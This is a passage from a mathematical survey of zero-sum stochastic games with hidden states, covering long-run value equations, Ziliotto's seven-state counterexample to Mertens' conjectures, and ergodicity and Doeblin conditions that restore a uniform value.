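The equation can hold even when h is discontinuous. In one example that Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk discuss, each state between 0 and 1 moves to 0 after one stage, and the cost is 1 at every state except 0. The relative value function is 0 at 0 and 1 elsewhere, and the equation holds with γ = 0. They prove the equation for one controller when the relative values converge at every state, cannot drop suddenly near any state by an amount that persists as α changes, and satisfy an integrability condition. *Fatou's Lemma in Its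 Classic Form and Lebesgue's Convergence Theorems* (2019) shows that the no-drop condition, called lower semi-equicontinuity, restores the usual form of Fatou's lemma under weak convergence.

The inequality can hold when the equation does not, as in an example by Cavazos-Cadena with one controller and countably many states, cited by Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk. The strategies are still optimal, because the summation uses only the inequalities. If player 1's inequality is strict at some beliefs, player 1 gains more than γ there, and these surpluses raise the lower bound on the average payoff. But against ν*, the long-run average cannot exceed γ, so the average surplus per stage tends to zero when both players use their optimal strategies.

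### Guarantees at every horizon

The inequalities Saha derives before letting n tend to infinity also bound the average payoff over n stages. Suppose the relative values h̄ and h̲ are bounded, and let D be the larger of sup h̄ − inf h̄ and sup h̲ − inf h̲. For every n, every starting belief and every strategy of the opponent, μ* earns player 1 an average of at least γ − D/n, and ν* holds player 1 to at most γ + D/n. The n-stage value is therefore within D/n of γ. This makes γ the uniform value, and each player attains it with a single stationary strategy, not a different one for each ε. In the Big Match, by contrast, player 1 has to keep track of player 2's past actions to guarantee anything near the value.

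The strategies also do well under discounting. If we weight the stage inequalities by (1−α)αᵏ and add them, we find that μ* gives Player 1 a normalised discounted payoff of at least γ − (1−α)D. Player 1 does not need to know α, and the total payoff is never more than D below what γ at every stage would give.

When W is unbounded, the error at horizon n depends on E W(Xₙ)/n. Under Assumption A2, this term vanishes as n grows for each fixed pair of strategies. That is enough for the liminf criterion, where player 2 commits to one strategy for the whole infinite game. A uniform value needs the term to vanish at a common rate for all strategies, since player 2 might otherwise be able to delay the convergence by choosing a different strategy for each horizon. The scalar system meets this requirement, because the average of |Xₙ| never exceeds its starting value by more than 3.6. If the bound on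 relative values and both inequalities also hold there, the error is again of order 1/n.

### The two-state game in the long run

In the blind version, with d = b − 1/2, the discounted value was

V_α(b) = 0.75/(1−α) − d²/(3(1−0.36α)).

Multiplying by 1−α and letting α tend to 1 gives γ = 0.75. With b* = 1/2 as the reference belief, the relative values converge to

h(b) = −d²/(3 × 0.64) = −d²/1.92.

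Today's value is 0.75 − d²/3, and the next belief is at distance 0.6d from 1/2. The right-hand side of the equation is therefore 0.75 − d²/3 − 0.36d²/1.92, which equals 0.75 − d²/1.92, as required.

The optimal lotteries do not depend on α, so the players go on choosing their first action with probability (2−b)/3. If they know the initial state, d is 1/2 in absolute value and h(b₀) is about −0.13. The summation then holds with equality, and the n-stage value is

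0.75 − 0.1302 (1 − 0.36ⁿ)/n.

This is 2/3 for one stage, 0.737 for ten and 0.7487 for a hundred. Except in very short games, it is very close to 0.75 − 0.13/n.

Now take the variant in which player 1's second action makes the state switch with probability 0.5, so that the next belief is exactly 1/2. Once the belief is 1/2 it stays there, and γ is still 0.75. The equation becomes

h(b) = −d²/3 + ((2−b)/3) · h(0.2+0.6b),

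where (2−b)/3 is the probability that player 1 takes the first action and so lets the belief return to 1/2 only gradually. Starting at b = 0.8 costs player 1 about 0.035 in total, compared with 0.047 in the original blind game. Control over the belief thus improves player 1's total payoff by a fixed amount without changing the long-run average.

In the noisy version the belief never settles. The players still treat each stage as if it were the last, and a stage at belief b is worth 0.75 − (b−1/2)²/3. As the last section showed, the distributions of the next belief from two starting beliefs are only 0.6 times as far apart as the beliefs themselves. The distribution of the belief therefore converges to a single long-run distribution, whatever the start. If B is a random belief with that distribution,

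γ = 0.75 − E[(B−1/2)²]/3.

Since B lies between 0 and 1, the squared distance is at most 1/4 and γ lies between 2/3 and 3/4. The filter gives a much sharper answer. Let z be the squared distance of the current belief from 1/2. Averaging over the two possible signals, the expected squared distance at the next stage is

f(z) = (0.09 + 0.1008z)/(1 − 0.5184z).

In the long run, the mean m of z must equal the mean of f(z). Because f is convex, the mean of f(z) is at least f(m), which implies m ≥ 0.1066. After many stages, the distance z from 1/2 lies between about 0.065 and 0.425. Convexity also implies that f lies on or below the straight line joining its end points on that range, which gives m ≤ 0.1075. Hence γ is about 0.714.

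| What the players learn about the state | Long-run value |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind) | 0.750 |
| A signal that is correct with probability 0.8 | 0.714 |
| The state itself | 0.667 |

The value of a stage changes by at most 1/3 per unit of belief, and the influence of the starting belief is multiplied by 0.6 at each stage. The relative values therefore differ by at most (1/3)/(1−0.6), or about 0.83. From any starting belief, the average over 100 stages of optimal play is within 0.01 of the long-run value.

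### Stages of random length

Ghosh and Goswami (2008), in *Partially observed semi-Markov zero-sum games with average payoff*, had already proved that a saddle point exists in a related game on a countable state space. In a semi-Markov game, the time between changes of state is random, and the average payoff is per unit of time. They also replace the hidden state by its conditional distribution, but they solve the long-run equation directly instead of taking the limit of discounted values as the discount vanishes.

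With r(b,u,v) for the expected payoff until the next change of state and t(b,u,v) for the expected time until then, the long-run equation is

h(b) = val [ r(b,u,v) − γ t(b,u,v) + ∫ h(b′) q(db′|b,u,v) ].

Time now has a price of γ per unit. When every stage lasts exactly one unit, this is the earlier equation.

Ghosh and Goswami use a span contraction, where the span of a function is the gap between its highest and lowest values. In its usual form, the method replaces γ with a trial value g. If the distributions of the next belief always overlap by some minimum amount, applying the right-hand side to two functions shrinks the span of their difference by a fixed factor. The equation then has a solution up to a constant ρ(g), the average payoff per stage after subtracting g times the expected time. Raising g lowers every net payoff in proportion to the expected time, so ρ is Lipschitz continuous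 and strictly decreasing, provided that expected times lie between two positive bounds. Its only zero is γ. Ghosh and Goswami characterise the value as the unique zero of a Lipschitz continuous function and give a value iteration scheme to compute it.

The blind game, started at belief 1/2, shows the method in its simplest form. Suppose that a stage lasts two units of time if player 1 takes the first action and one unit otherwise. The belief stays at 1/2, so h plays no part, and at price g the players face this game:

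| | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: first action | 1.5 − 2g | −2g |
| Player 1: second action | −g | 1.5 − g |

Its value is ρ(g) = 0.75 − 1.5g, which is zero at g = 0.5, so γ = 0.5 per unit of time. Player 1 still chooses each action with equal probability and earns 0.75 per stage, and stages last 1.5 units of time on average. Player 2 now chooses the first action with probability 2/3 to offset the advantage player 1's second action gets from taking less time.

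The method covers fewer games if one imposes the overlap requirement on beliefs and allows every bounded function. The noisy game fails this requirement because two different beliefs strictly between 0 and 1 never lead to a common next belief, but the Lipschitz argument above still solves that game.

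## Games in which no long-run value exists

The proof that a long-run value exists needed a bound on the relative values that does not depend on α. In some games with public signals and a few states, no such bound exists, and the normalised discounted values keep oscillating as α approaches 1.

### Mertens' conjectures

In 1987 Jean-François Mertens published two conjectures about finite zero-sum games in which the players may receive any kind of signal about the state and about each other's actions:

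1. Every such game has an asymptotic value.
2. If player 1 observes everything that player 2 observes, player 1 can guarantee that value, to within any ε, with one strategy that works in all sufficiently long games.

With public signals and observed actions, each player observes everything the other observes. The second conjecture then applies to both players, so the two conjectures together would imply that every such game has a uniform value. Both hold when the players see the state, and game theorists have proved them for many classes of games with hidden information. Ziliotto (2016), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, refuted both conjectures with a game that has seven states, two actions for each player and two public signals.

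### The seven-state game

Player 1 earns 0 in three of the states and 1 in the other four, and each side contains one absorbing state. In the remaining states only one player's action matters, player 1's on the 0 side and player 2's on the 1 side. That player either waits or quits. After a wait, both players see a signal that is good or bad with probability 1/2 each, whatever the state. The state then moves as follows (the names of the states are descriptive, not the article's):

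| State | Wait, good signal | Wait, bad signal | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-unsafe | 0-unsafe or 0-safe, equally likely | 0-unsafe | 0 forever |
| 0-safe | 0-safe | 0-unsafe | 1-unsafe |
| 1-unsafe | 1-middle | 1-unsafe | 1 forever |
| 1-middle | 1-safe (3/4) or 1-unsafe (1/4) | 1-unsafe | 1 forever |
| 1-safe | 1-safe | 1-unsafe | 0-unsafe |

Player 1 wants to move the game from the side with payoff 0 to the side with payoff 1, and player 2 wants to move it back. A player can do this by quitting, but only from a safe state. Quitting from any other state fixes the payoff forever, at 0 if player 1 quits and at 1 if player 2 quits. The players learn from the signal after quitting whether the move succeeded, so they always know the current payoff, as Mertens and Neyman's strategy requires.

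The players don't always know whether the current state is safe, but they do know it when play arrives at 0-unsafe. Each good signal then halves the probability that the state is still unsafe, so after n good signals in a row player 1 can quit at a risk of 2⁻ⁿ. A bad signal makes the players certain again that the state is unsafe, and the run starts over. Getting n good signals in a row takes as long as tossing n heads in a row with a fair coin, 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 stages on average. To reduce the risk to 1/64, player 1 therefore spends about 126 stages at payoff 0.

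The middle state slightly restricts player 2's choice of risk. Player 2's risk is 1/4 after two good signals and 1/16 after four, and odd-numbered good signals leave it unchanged. Player 1 can therefore choose among the risks 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but player 2 only among 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. The game is otherwise symmetric between the players.

### Why the values oscillate

Suppose player 1 quits whenever the risk has fallen to r. The wait takes about 2/r stages, and each stage uses up a share 1−α of the normalised payoff still to come. Player 1 therefore loses about

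r + 2(1−α)/r

of that payoff in each attempt, the first part through the risk and the second through the delay. The sum is smallest at r = √(2(1−α)), where it equals 2√(2(1−α)). More patient players thus wait longer and take smaller risks, without limit as α tends to 1. The same calculation applies to player 2.

Let L₁ and L₂ be the exact losses of the two players per attempt, and let w be the normalised value from 1-unsafe. While player 2 is waiting, and forever if player 2's attempt fails, player 1 earns 1. That accounts for a share L₂ of the total. The rest passes to the 0 side, where a share L₁ of it earns 0 before play returns to 1-unsafe. Hence w = L₂ + (1−L₂)(1−L₁)w, or

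w = L₂ / (L₁ + L₂ − L₁L₂).

Each player does best by minimizing their own loss, whatever the other does. When both losses are small, w is close to L₂/(L₁+L₂), which depends only on the ratio of the losses.

If 1−α = 2⁻⁽⁴ᵐ⁺¹⁾ for a whole number m, the ideal risk is 2⁻²ᵐ, which both players can choose. Their losses are then equal, and w tends to 1/2 as m grows. If 1−α = 2⁻⁽⁴ᵐ⁺³⁾, the ideal risk is 2⁻⁽²ᵐ⁺¹⁾, which only player 1 can choose. Player 2 has to take half or twice that risk and loses 2.5√(2(1−α)) instead of 2√(2(1−α)). The limit of w is then 2.5/(2+2.5) = 5/9. The exact formula gives these values:

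| 1−α | Good signals before player 1 quits | Good signals before player 2 quits | Normalised value from 1-unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹³ | 6 | 6 | 0.508 |
| 2⁻¹⁵ | 7 | 8 | 0.559 |
| 2⁻¹⁷ | 8 | 8 | 0.502 |
| 2⁻¹⁹ | 9 | 10 | 0.556 |

The value varies continuously with α, so every number between 1/2 and 5/9 is also a limit point. The oscillation would stop if good signals beyond some number N no longer lowered the risk, because only finitely many beliefs could then arise and the values would converge by Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem. The hidden state allows ever smaller risks, and the players continue to benefit from them.

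Ziliotto needed a second construction to show that the n-stage values can also fail to converge. In it, player 1 can take only risks that are powers of 2⁻ᵏ, and player 2 only powers of 4⁻ᵏ, which requires 3k+4 states. The discounted values then have the limit points 1/2 and

(2ᵏ + 2⁻ᵏ)/(2ᵏ + 2⁻ᵏ + 2).

The second is 5/9 for k = 1, 0.68 for k = 2 and about 0.94 for k = 5. For large k the oscillation is also slow, since 1−α has to shrink by a factor of 2⁴ᵏ for one cycle. The discounted value hardly changes over long stretches, and during these stretches the n-stage value stays close to the discounted value with 1−α = 1/n. So for large enough k the n-stage values oscillate too.

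The original game can be treated directly. *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (2015) proves, for a class of games that includes these, that the n-stage values converge uniformly if and only if the normalised discounted values do, and that the limits are then equal. The n-stage values of the seven-state game therefore do not converge, and the game has no uniform value.

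Renault and Ziliotto built a similar game that is not zero-sum. With one choice of parameters, both players' equilibrium payoffs lie between 0.25 and 0.35 for some discount factors and between 0.65 and 0.75 for others.

### Where the vanishing discount method fails

In the discounted game, both players have optimal pure stationary strategies for each discount factor α. But the normalised values converge to 1/2 along one sequence of discount factors and to 5/9 along another, so their limit γ does not exist.

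The starting belief is not the problem either, because the normalised values from any two beliefs that can arise before absorption grow together as α tends to 1. What fails is the bound on the relative values. Player 1 earns nothing between 0-unsafe and 1-unsafe, so the normalised value from 0-unsafe is (1−L₁)w. The difference in total discounted payoff is therefore

V_α(1-unsafe) − V_α(0-unsafe) = L₁w/(1−α).

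Since L₁ shrinks only like √(1−α), this difference grows like 1/√(1−α). It is about 128 at 1−α = 2⁻¹³ and 512 at 2⁻¹⁷. The relative value functions therefore have no finite limit to substitute into the two players' long-run inequalities.

An unbounded difference does not by itself rule out a limit, as Renault's game with one non-absorbing state showed.

Saha's theorem would also supply stationary optimal strategies, but stationary strategies are useless in the long run in the seven-state game. Suppose player 1 always quits after six good signals, at a risk of 1/64. Player 2 can reply by always waiting for twelve, at a risk of 1/4096. Play is eventually absorbed, and the chance that it ends at 1 forever is only about 0.015. Player 2 can bring this chance as close to zero as desired by waiting longer. Therefore no stationary strategy guarantees player 1 more than 0, and by the same argument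 none guarantees player 2 less than 1. To do better, a player has to become more cautious as play goes on, at a pace that depends on the opponent's past actions.

Saha's other assumptions hold here, as they do in every finite game, but the positive density assumption fails. For example, quitting from 0-safe always leads to 1-unsafe. Chatterjee and colleagues' mixing condition for hidden stochastic games also excludes such examples, as does the one in *Uniform Value and Decidability in Ergodic Blind Stochastic Games* (2024) for blind stochastic games.

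### The same game without signals

A blind game can also lack a long-run value. Ziliotto shows this with a variant that has the same seven states but no signals. The players see only each other's actions, which serve the same purpose as the signals in the original game.

Each player has two ways of waiting, heads and tails, besides quitting. On the 0 side, matching choices have the effect of a good signal and different choices that of a bad one. On the 1 side, these effects are reversed. A match therefore suits player 1 on either side, by helping player 1's own run or breaking player 2's, and a mismatch suits player 2. This is matching pennies, where each player's safest choice is to toss a fair coin. As long as one player does so, the other cannot influence whether the choices match, and the outcome is a public fair coin toss, exactly like the signal in the original game. Quitting on the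 opponent's side normally ends play forever at the quitting player's worst payoff, so neither player has a reason to do so.

The discounted values from 1-unsafe are the same as before, so they have the same limit points. In the earlier blind two-state example, the belief soon settled near 1/2 whatever the players did, but blindness alone does not ensure this.

The oscillation can also occur without hidden states if players have infinitely many actions, which play the same role as the infinitely many beliefs in the seven-state game. Ziliotto gives an example with four visible states, in two of which one player chooses a number between 0 and 1. If player 1 chooses x on the 0 side, play moves to the 1 side with probability x − x² and ends at 0 forever with probability x². Player 1 therefore waits about 1/x stages to leave the 0 side, with a risk of about x of ending at 0 forever instead of crossing.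 Player 2 has the same kind of choice on the 1 side, but only among 0 and the powers of 1/4. The limit points are again 1/2 and 5/9. Vigeral had found a more complicated game of this sort in 2013, and Renault includes a simple one in the tutorial.

After these counterexamples, the question became which games satisfy Mertens' conjectures. *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information* (Ziliotto, 2021) proposes a new conjecture that both of Mertens' statements hold if the state has one part that both players see and another that may be hidden, and the hidden part never returns to a value it has left. Ordinary stochastic games, where nothing is hidden, and games with a fixed hidden state meet this condition. The seven-state game does not, because its hidden part keeps moving between safe and unsafe. The article proves Mertens' statements for games in which play can leave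 the initial state only once and each player starts with private information about a fixed parameter.

### A value for infinite play

The seven-state game does have a value if the payoff is the expected limsup of the average payoffs. The theorem of Gimbert and colleagues covers this payoff along with every other bounded Borel function f of the course of play. Its proof uses a different reduction from the belief game:

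1. Take the whole public record as the state of a new game. Both players see it, and only finitely many records are possible at each stage.
2. Replace f, which may depend on the hidden states, by its average f̂ over all sequences of hidden states, given the infinite record. The players' strategies cancel out of this average for the same reason that they cancel out of the filter.
3. Apply a theorem that Donald Martin proved in 1998 and that Maitra and Sudderth extended to stochastic games. It gives a value to any game with an observed state and a bounded Borel payoff.

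Most of the work is in the second step. Standard probability theory provides the distribution of the hidden states given the record for one fixed pair of strategies, but the proof requires a single distribution that is correct for all pairs. Gimbert and colleagues compute it for finite records, show that it converges as the record grows, and extend the limit to the whole infinite sequence of hidden states.

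Unlike the belief game, this reduction handles the limsup. In the earlier example with a fixed hidden state of +1 or −1, f̂ is the average of the limsup itself, so it equals 1, as in the original game.

The theorem can hold even when the n-stage values Vₙ diverge, because it applies to each payoff function separately. The average of the first n payoffs is a Borel function of the play, so the theorem gives the n-stage game a value, which is Vₙ. It also gives a value to the game with the limsup payoff, but it does not relate these values to one another. In each n-stage game, the players can choose how long to wait based on n, which they cannot do in the infinite game because it has no horizon.

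Let w* be the limsup value. For every ε > 0, player 1 has a strategy that keeps the expected limsup of the average payoffs at or above w* − ε, whatever player 2 does. Against any given strategy of player 2, the averages repeatedly reach high levels, but at times that depend on that strategy, so the average at a horizon fixed in advance may be low. If, for every ε > 0, both players had strategies that guaranteed w* up to ε at all horizons beyond some common N, then w* would be the uniform value and Vₙ would converge to it, but Vₙ does not converge in these games.

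The theorem does not cover Saha's criterion, but it gives a value for the expected liminf of the averages and another for the expected limsup. The lower and upper values under Saha's criterion lie between these numbers. If these numbers are equal, the seven-state game also has a value under Saha's criterion. If they differ, the question remains open, because the failure of Vₙ to converge does not settle it.

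### What the second player adds

These difficulties disappear when there is only one player. As Gimbert and colleagues recount, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that a one-player problem with finitely many hidden states, actions and signals always has a uniform value, without any positivity or mixing condition. Renault's *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (2008) extended the result to arbitrary sets of actions and signals. The uniform value is also the highest liminf of expected averages that the player can achieve, so Saha's criterion gives the same number.

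The finite number of hidden states matters. Lehrer and Sorin found a one-player problem with countably many states, all of them visible, that has no uniform value. With finitely many states, the normalised values from two beliefs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the beliefs, for every horizon and every α. The seven-state game also has this property, so it is not enough to guarantee a long-run value when there are two players.

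Suppose that one half of the seven-state game is played alone, with player 1 starting at 0-unsafe and earning 1 forever after reaching 1-unsafe. The normalised value is 1 − L₁, which tends to 1 as α tends to 1. At 1−α = 2⁻¹⁵ it is 0.9845 if player 1 can wait for seven good signals, and 0.9808 if player 1 can only wait for an even number of them. The restriction lowers the value by less than 0.004, and this difference tends to 0 as α tends to 1.

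In the full game, the same restriction on player 2 raises the value from 0.504 to 0.559. The payoff depends on the ratio of the two players' losses, and because both losses vanish, their ratio need not converge. With only one player, a slightly suboptimal plan lowers the payoff only slightly, but against an opponent equally close to perfect play, the same small error determines how the whole payoff is divided.

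### When stages become very short

All of these games run in discrete time. To approximate continuous time, one can let each stage last a short time Δ and multiply both the probability of every change of state and the stage's discount weight 1−α by Δ. For games in which the players see the state, Neyman showed in 2013 that, as Δ tends to 0, the value converges to that of the original game with 1−α replaced by (1−α)/(2−α). The values of the original and continuous-time games therefore have the same limit as α tends to 1.

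Novikov found that this fails with public signals. The counterexample has six states and resembles the seven-state game, except that the payoffs are −1 and 1 and the signal reveals only which side the players are on. As in the blind game, the players' mixed actions create the random outcomes that change the belief. In discrete time the discounted values do not converge as α tends to 1. They do converge if Δ tends to 0 first and α then tends to 1. The limit is −5/11 when play starts in the unsafe state on player 1's side and 7/11 when it starts in the unsafe state on player 2's side.

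Let p be the probability that the state on player 1's side is unsafe. In discrete time, waiting halves p with probability 1/2 and otherwise resets it to 1, so player 1 can wait for enough good outcomes in a row to make p as small as they like. With stages of length Δ, a good outcome only lowers p to p − Δp/2, and a bad one raises it to p + Δ(1−p). The expected change per stage is Δ(2−3p)/4, which is zero at p = 2/3. As Δ tends to 0, each unit of time contains many small steps and their randomness averages out, so p drifts down from 1 towards 2/3 and never gets below it. On player 2's side the corresponding level is 3/4.

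In the continuous-time limit, patient players therefore quit at risks close to 2/3 and 3/4. If w₋ and w₊ are the long-run values from the two unsafe states, then

w₋ = (1/3)w₊ − 2/3 and w₊ = (1/4)w₋ + 3/4,

and the solution is w₋ = −5/11 and w₊ = 7/11. Neither player can go on reducing the risk as α tends to 1, so a few attempts settle the game and there is nothing left to oscillate.

Shorter stages can change the long-run value even in a one-player game. In an example that Novikov credits to Vigeral, the player sees no signals and has two actions. One swaps the two states, and the other ends the game with a permanent payoff of −1 from the first state or 1 from the second. A player who knows that the state is the first one swaps, then stops, and earns 1 in the long run. If each stage has length Δ, the swap succeeds only with probability Δ, and the best long-run payoff is the larger of 2Δ−1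 and 0. For Δ ≤ 1/2, swapping can never make the second state more likely than the first, so the player does best never to stop, earning 0.

Novikov (2026) proves in *Strategies in POMDPs with Stage Duration* that, for one player whose signal is a fixed function of the state, the long-run value never rises when stages get shorter. The value also converges as the stage duration Δ tends to 0. The proof turns any strategy for short stages into one for long stages. At each long stage, the player takes the action that the original strategy would have taken when the state was about to change. With random signals the result can fail, because short stages let the player collect many signals before the state changes.

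For the six-state game, Novikov conjectures that the discounted values do not converge for any fixed stage length Δ, but that their oscillations shrink to zero as Δ does. It is an open question whether every finite blind game has a limit in continuous time.

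## Conditions that restore the value, and what can be computed

In the seven-state game, a single badly timed decision can fix the payoff forever. Chatterjee, Lurie, Saona and Ziliotto study finite games in which no stage has such a permanent effect. Their conditions require the influence of the starting belief to die out whatever the players do. Under these conditions, the game has a uniform value and an algorithm can approximate it. No algorithm can do this for all finite games.

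### Ergodic blind games

In a blind game, the filter uses only one matrix P(u,v) for each pair of actions, and the belief after a sequence of actions is b₀ times the product of the corresponding matrices. If all rows of this product are equal, the belief equals that common row for every b₀.

The ergodicity coefficient e(P) measures how far a matrix P is from this case. It is the largest total variation distance between two rows of P, so it is 0 when all rows are equal and 1 when some pair of states has no possible next state in common. After two beliefs are multiplied by P, the distance between them is at most e(P) times what it was before, so e(PQ) ≤ e(P)e(Q).

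A blind game is ergodic if, for every ε > 0, there is a number m such that every product of m of its matrices has a coefficient of at most ε. *Uniform Value and Decidability in Ergodic Blind Stochastic Games* proves that such a game has a uniform value, which is the same for every starting belief.

In the blind version of the two-state example, the only matrix has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so the coefficient is 0.6. After m stages, the distance between any two starting beliefs is 0.6ᵐ times its initial value. This factor is 0.0101 for nine stages and 0.0060 for ten, so it takes ten stages to bring all starting beliefs within 0.01 of each other.

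The definition covers every sequence of actions because the influence of the initial state can disappear when any one action is repeated but persist when the player switches between actions. Suppose there are three states and one active player with two actions, both of which leave state 1 unchanged. The first action moves state 2 to 3 and state 3 to 1, while the second moves state 2 to 1 and state 3 to 2. Playing either action twice leads to state 1 from every state. But if the player keeps alternating the two, beginning with the first, a game that starts in state 2 returns there every two stages, while a game that starts in state 1 stays there.

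An algorithm can check whether a game is ergodic. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) treats the case of one blind player, using a theorem by Azaria Paz. With k hidden states, the game is ergodic exactly when every product of (3ᵏ − 2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1)/2 of its transition matrices has an ergodicity coefficient below 1. The number of matrices in each product is 1 for two states, 6 for three and 28,501 for ten. The memory needed for the check may grow exponentially with the size of the game.

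A simple sufficient condition for a game to be ergodic is that every transition matrix has at least one column without zeros. This means that, for each pair of actions, some state can be reached in one step from every state. Any blind game therefore becomes ergodic if, at every stage, the state has a small probability of being redrawn from a fixed distribution. Ziliotto's blind game, which has no long-run value, gains one when this probability is 1 in 1,000. The theorem does not imply that these values converge as the probability tends to zero.

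Blind games can also have a value when their starting point continues to matter. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a 2015 theorem by Xavier Venel that blind games have a uniform value under commutativity assumptions, roughly that the order of the actions does not matter.

### Primitive games

Signals make the analysis harder because the players rescale the belief after each one, which can move two beliefs farther apart. If the state in the noisy example switched with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, a signal for state 1 would take the beliefs 0 and 0.1 to about 0.31 and 0.47.

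With two hidden states, comparing the log-odds ln(b/(1−b)) of the two beliefs works better. In the noisy example, a signal multiplies the odds of both beliefs by the same factor, so the difference between their log-odds stays the same. Only the random switching of the state changes this difference, always reducing it.

The Birkhoff coefficient β(P) is the largest fraction of this distance, or of its analogue for more states, that can remain after multiplication by P. If P has a zero entry, β(P) is set to 1. Otherwise let ψ be the smallest value of

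P(i,k)P(j,l) / (P(j,k)P(i,l))

over all pairs of rows i, j and all pairs of columns k, l. Then β(P) = (1−√ψ)/(1+√ψ). Like the ergodicity coefficient, it satisfies β(PQ) ≤ β(P)β(Q).

A game is primitive if, for some number m, every product of m of the matrices P(u,v,y) has only positive entries, whatever the actions and signals. The Birkhoff coefficients of long products then tend to zero at a rate that does not depend on the actions or signals. If two players with different starting beliefs see the same record, the total variation distance between their current beliefs is at most the Birkhoff coefficient of the corresponding product.

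Chatterjee and colleagues state this bound for the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, so their bound needs a factor of 2. For example, one blind stage of the example game takes the beliefs 1 and 0 to 0.8 and 0.2. The absolute differences then add up to 1.2, but the coefficient is 0.6. The missing factor does not affect their conclusions.

In the noisy example, the matrix for a signal for state 1 has rows (0.64, 0.04) and (0.16, 0.16). So

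ψ = (0.04 × 0.16)/(0.64 × 0.16) = 1/16 and β = (1 − 1/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 0.6,

and by symmetry the other signal gives the same result. The accuracy of the signal cancels out of ψ, so β would still be 0.6 if the signal were correct 99% of the time. As an illustration, the log-odds of the beliefs 0.5 and 0.9 differ by 2.20. After a signal for state 1 the beliefs are 0.8 and about 0.92, and the difference is 1.05. Ten common signals bring any two starting beliefs within 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, of each other, as in the blind version.

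Every finite game that satisfies Saha's positivity assumption is primitive with m = 1. Primitivity is more general, because individual matrices may contain zeros as long as all sufficiently long products contain none. To determine whether a game with k hidden states is primitive, it is enough to check products of 2ᵏ matrices.

### The Doeblin condition

Both conditions imply a weaker one, which Chatterjee and colleagues name after the probabilist Wolfgang Doeblin. A game is Doeblin if, for every ε > 0, there are a number m and a probability δ > 0 such that the following holds for every pair of strategies. There is a belief b̄ such that, from every starting belief, the belief after m stages is within ε of b̄ with probability at least δ. The belief b̄ may depend on the strategies but not on the starting belief. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between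 the probabilities they assign to each state.

Ergodic blind games are Doeblin because, for any strategies, some sequence of m action pairs occurs with probability at least 1/Nᵐ, where N is the number of action pairs. In a blind game this probability does not depend on the starting belief, and ergodicity ensures that the sequence leads to nearly the same belief from every starting belief. The argument for primitive games is similar, except that one fixes a signal and takes each player's most likely action at each stage. The resulting sequence of actions and signals has positive probability from every hidden state, since the product of its matrices has only positive entries.

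The converse fails, since a Doeblin game need not be primitive. Suppose that at each stage both players see a fair coin toss. On heads the hidden state becomes state 1, and on tails it stays the same. With probability 1/2 the next belief puts all its weight on state 1, so the game is Doeblin with m = 1 and δ = 1/2. But a run of tails leaves every belief unchanged, so two different starting beliefs can stay apart for any number of stages, and the game is not primitive.

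The name comes from a classical condition for Markov chains, which is the minorisation condition for observed games with the same positive δ at every state. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the classical condition as equivalent to theirs for Markov chains, but it is stronger. The blind example violates the classical condition because different beliefs never lead to a common one, but it satisfies the new condition, which only requires them to lead to nearby beliefs.

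Every Doeblin game has a uniform value, which is the same from all starting beliefs.

### When forgetting is not enough

With signals, a natural analogue of ergodicity requires that any two starting beliefs lead to nearly the same belief after every long record possible from both. Chatterjee and colleagues call games with this property weakly ergodic and show that they need not have a uniform value. Their example is the seven-state game with an added signal that tells the players which side they are on, which they already know.

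To see that the game is weakly ergodic, take two beliefs on the 0 side. After n good signals, the probabilities they give to the unsafe state differ by at most 2⁻ⁿ, and a bad signal or a decision to quit makes the two beliefs identical. The 1 side works similarly.

The game is not Doeblin because a belief certain of one absorbing state never approaches a belief certain of the other. Weak ergodicity does not require these two beliefs to converge, since no record is possible from both. A weakly ergodic game is Doeblin if every record of the given length is also possible from every starting belief, by the same argument as for primitive games. The players' beliefs must therefore converge on every common record, and the records must not depend too strongly on the starting belief.

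### A finite game for blind players

One can prove that a value exists, and compute it, by replacing the continuum of beliefs with a finite set. The blind case is the simplest. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* gives a construction for one player, which also works for two if pairs of actions replace single actions.

1. Choose n so large that every product of n matrices has an ergodicity coefficient of at most ε, and divide play into blocks of n stages.
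2. Within a block, let the state of the finite game consist of the belief at the start of the block and the actions taken since. The current belief follows from these exactly.
3. At the end of the block, replace the product of the n matrices by a matrix whose rows all equal the average row of the product. The next block starts from that average row.

The average row depends on the n pairs of actions but not on the belief at the start of the block, so only finitely many beliefs can start a block. The replacement introduces an error at the end of each block, but the next block multiplies it by at most ε, so errors do not build up. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the absolute differences between the true and the approximate belief, summed over the states, never exceed 4ε.

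In both games the players see only actions, so every strategy in one is also a strategy in the other. If stage payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average payoffs from the same pair of strategies therefore differ by at most 4ε between the two games at every horizon. The finite game has a uniform value by Mertens and Neyman's theorem. Letting ε tend to zero gives the uniform value of the blind game.

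In the two-state example, a distance of 0.01 requires blocks of ten stages. There are four pairs of actions, so a block has 1 + 4 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 possible records. If every sequence of ten pairs led to a different average row, about a million beliefs could start a block, and the finite game would have about 370 billion states. Here every sequence leads to the belief 1/2, so a block starts at either b₀ or 1/2, which gives 699,050 states. The actions do not affect the belief, so all records that lead to the same belief can share one state. This leaves 11 states: the ten beliefs of the first block and the belief 1/2. The long-run value of this game is exactly 0.75.

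### The coupling for games with signals

With signals, a strategy no longer carries over unchanged between the finite game and the true game. Signal probabilities depend on the belief, so the signals in the two games eventually differ. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* identified this as the main obstacle to extending the method. Chatterjee and colleagues overcome it in their 2026 proof by coupling the two games.

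Their finite game uses a grid of beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/η, for a large whole number η. After every η stages, the game rounds the current belief to a nearby grid belief. Its state consists of the latest grid belief and the actions and signals since that rounding. The proof divides each block of η stages into sub-blocks of m stages, where m and δ come from the Doeblin condition for ε, and runs the original and finite games in parallel.

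1. At the start of each sub-block, compare the beliefs in the two games.
2. If they are within 2ε of each other, use the same pair of strategies in both games for the rest of the block. In each game, the players respond to that game's own signals.
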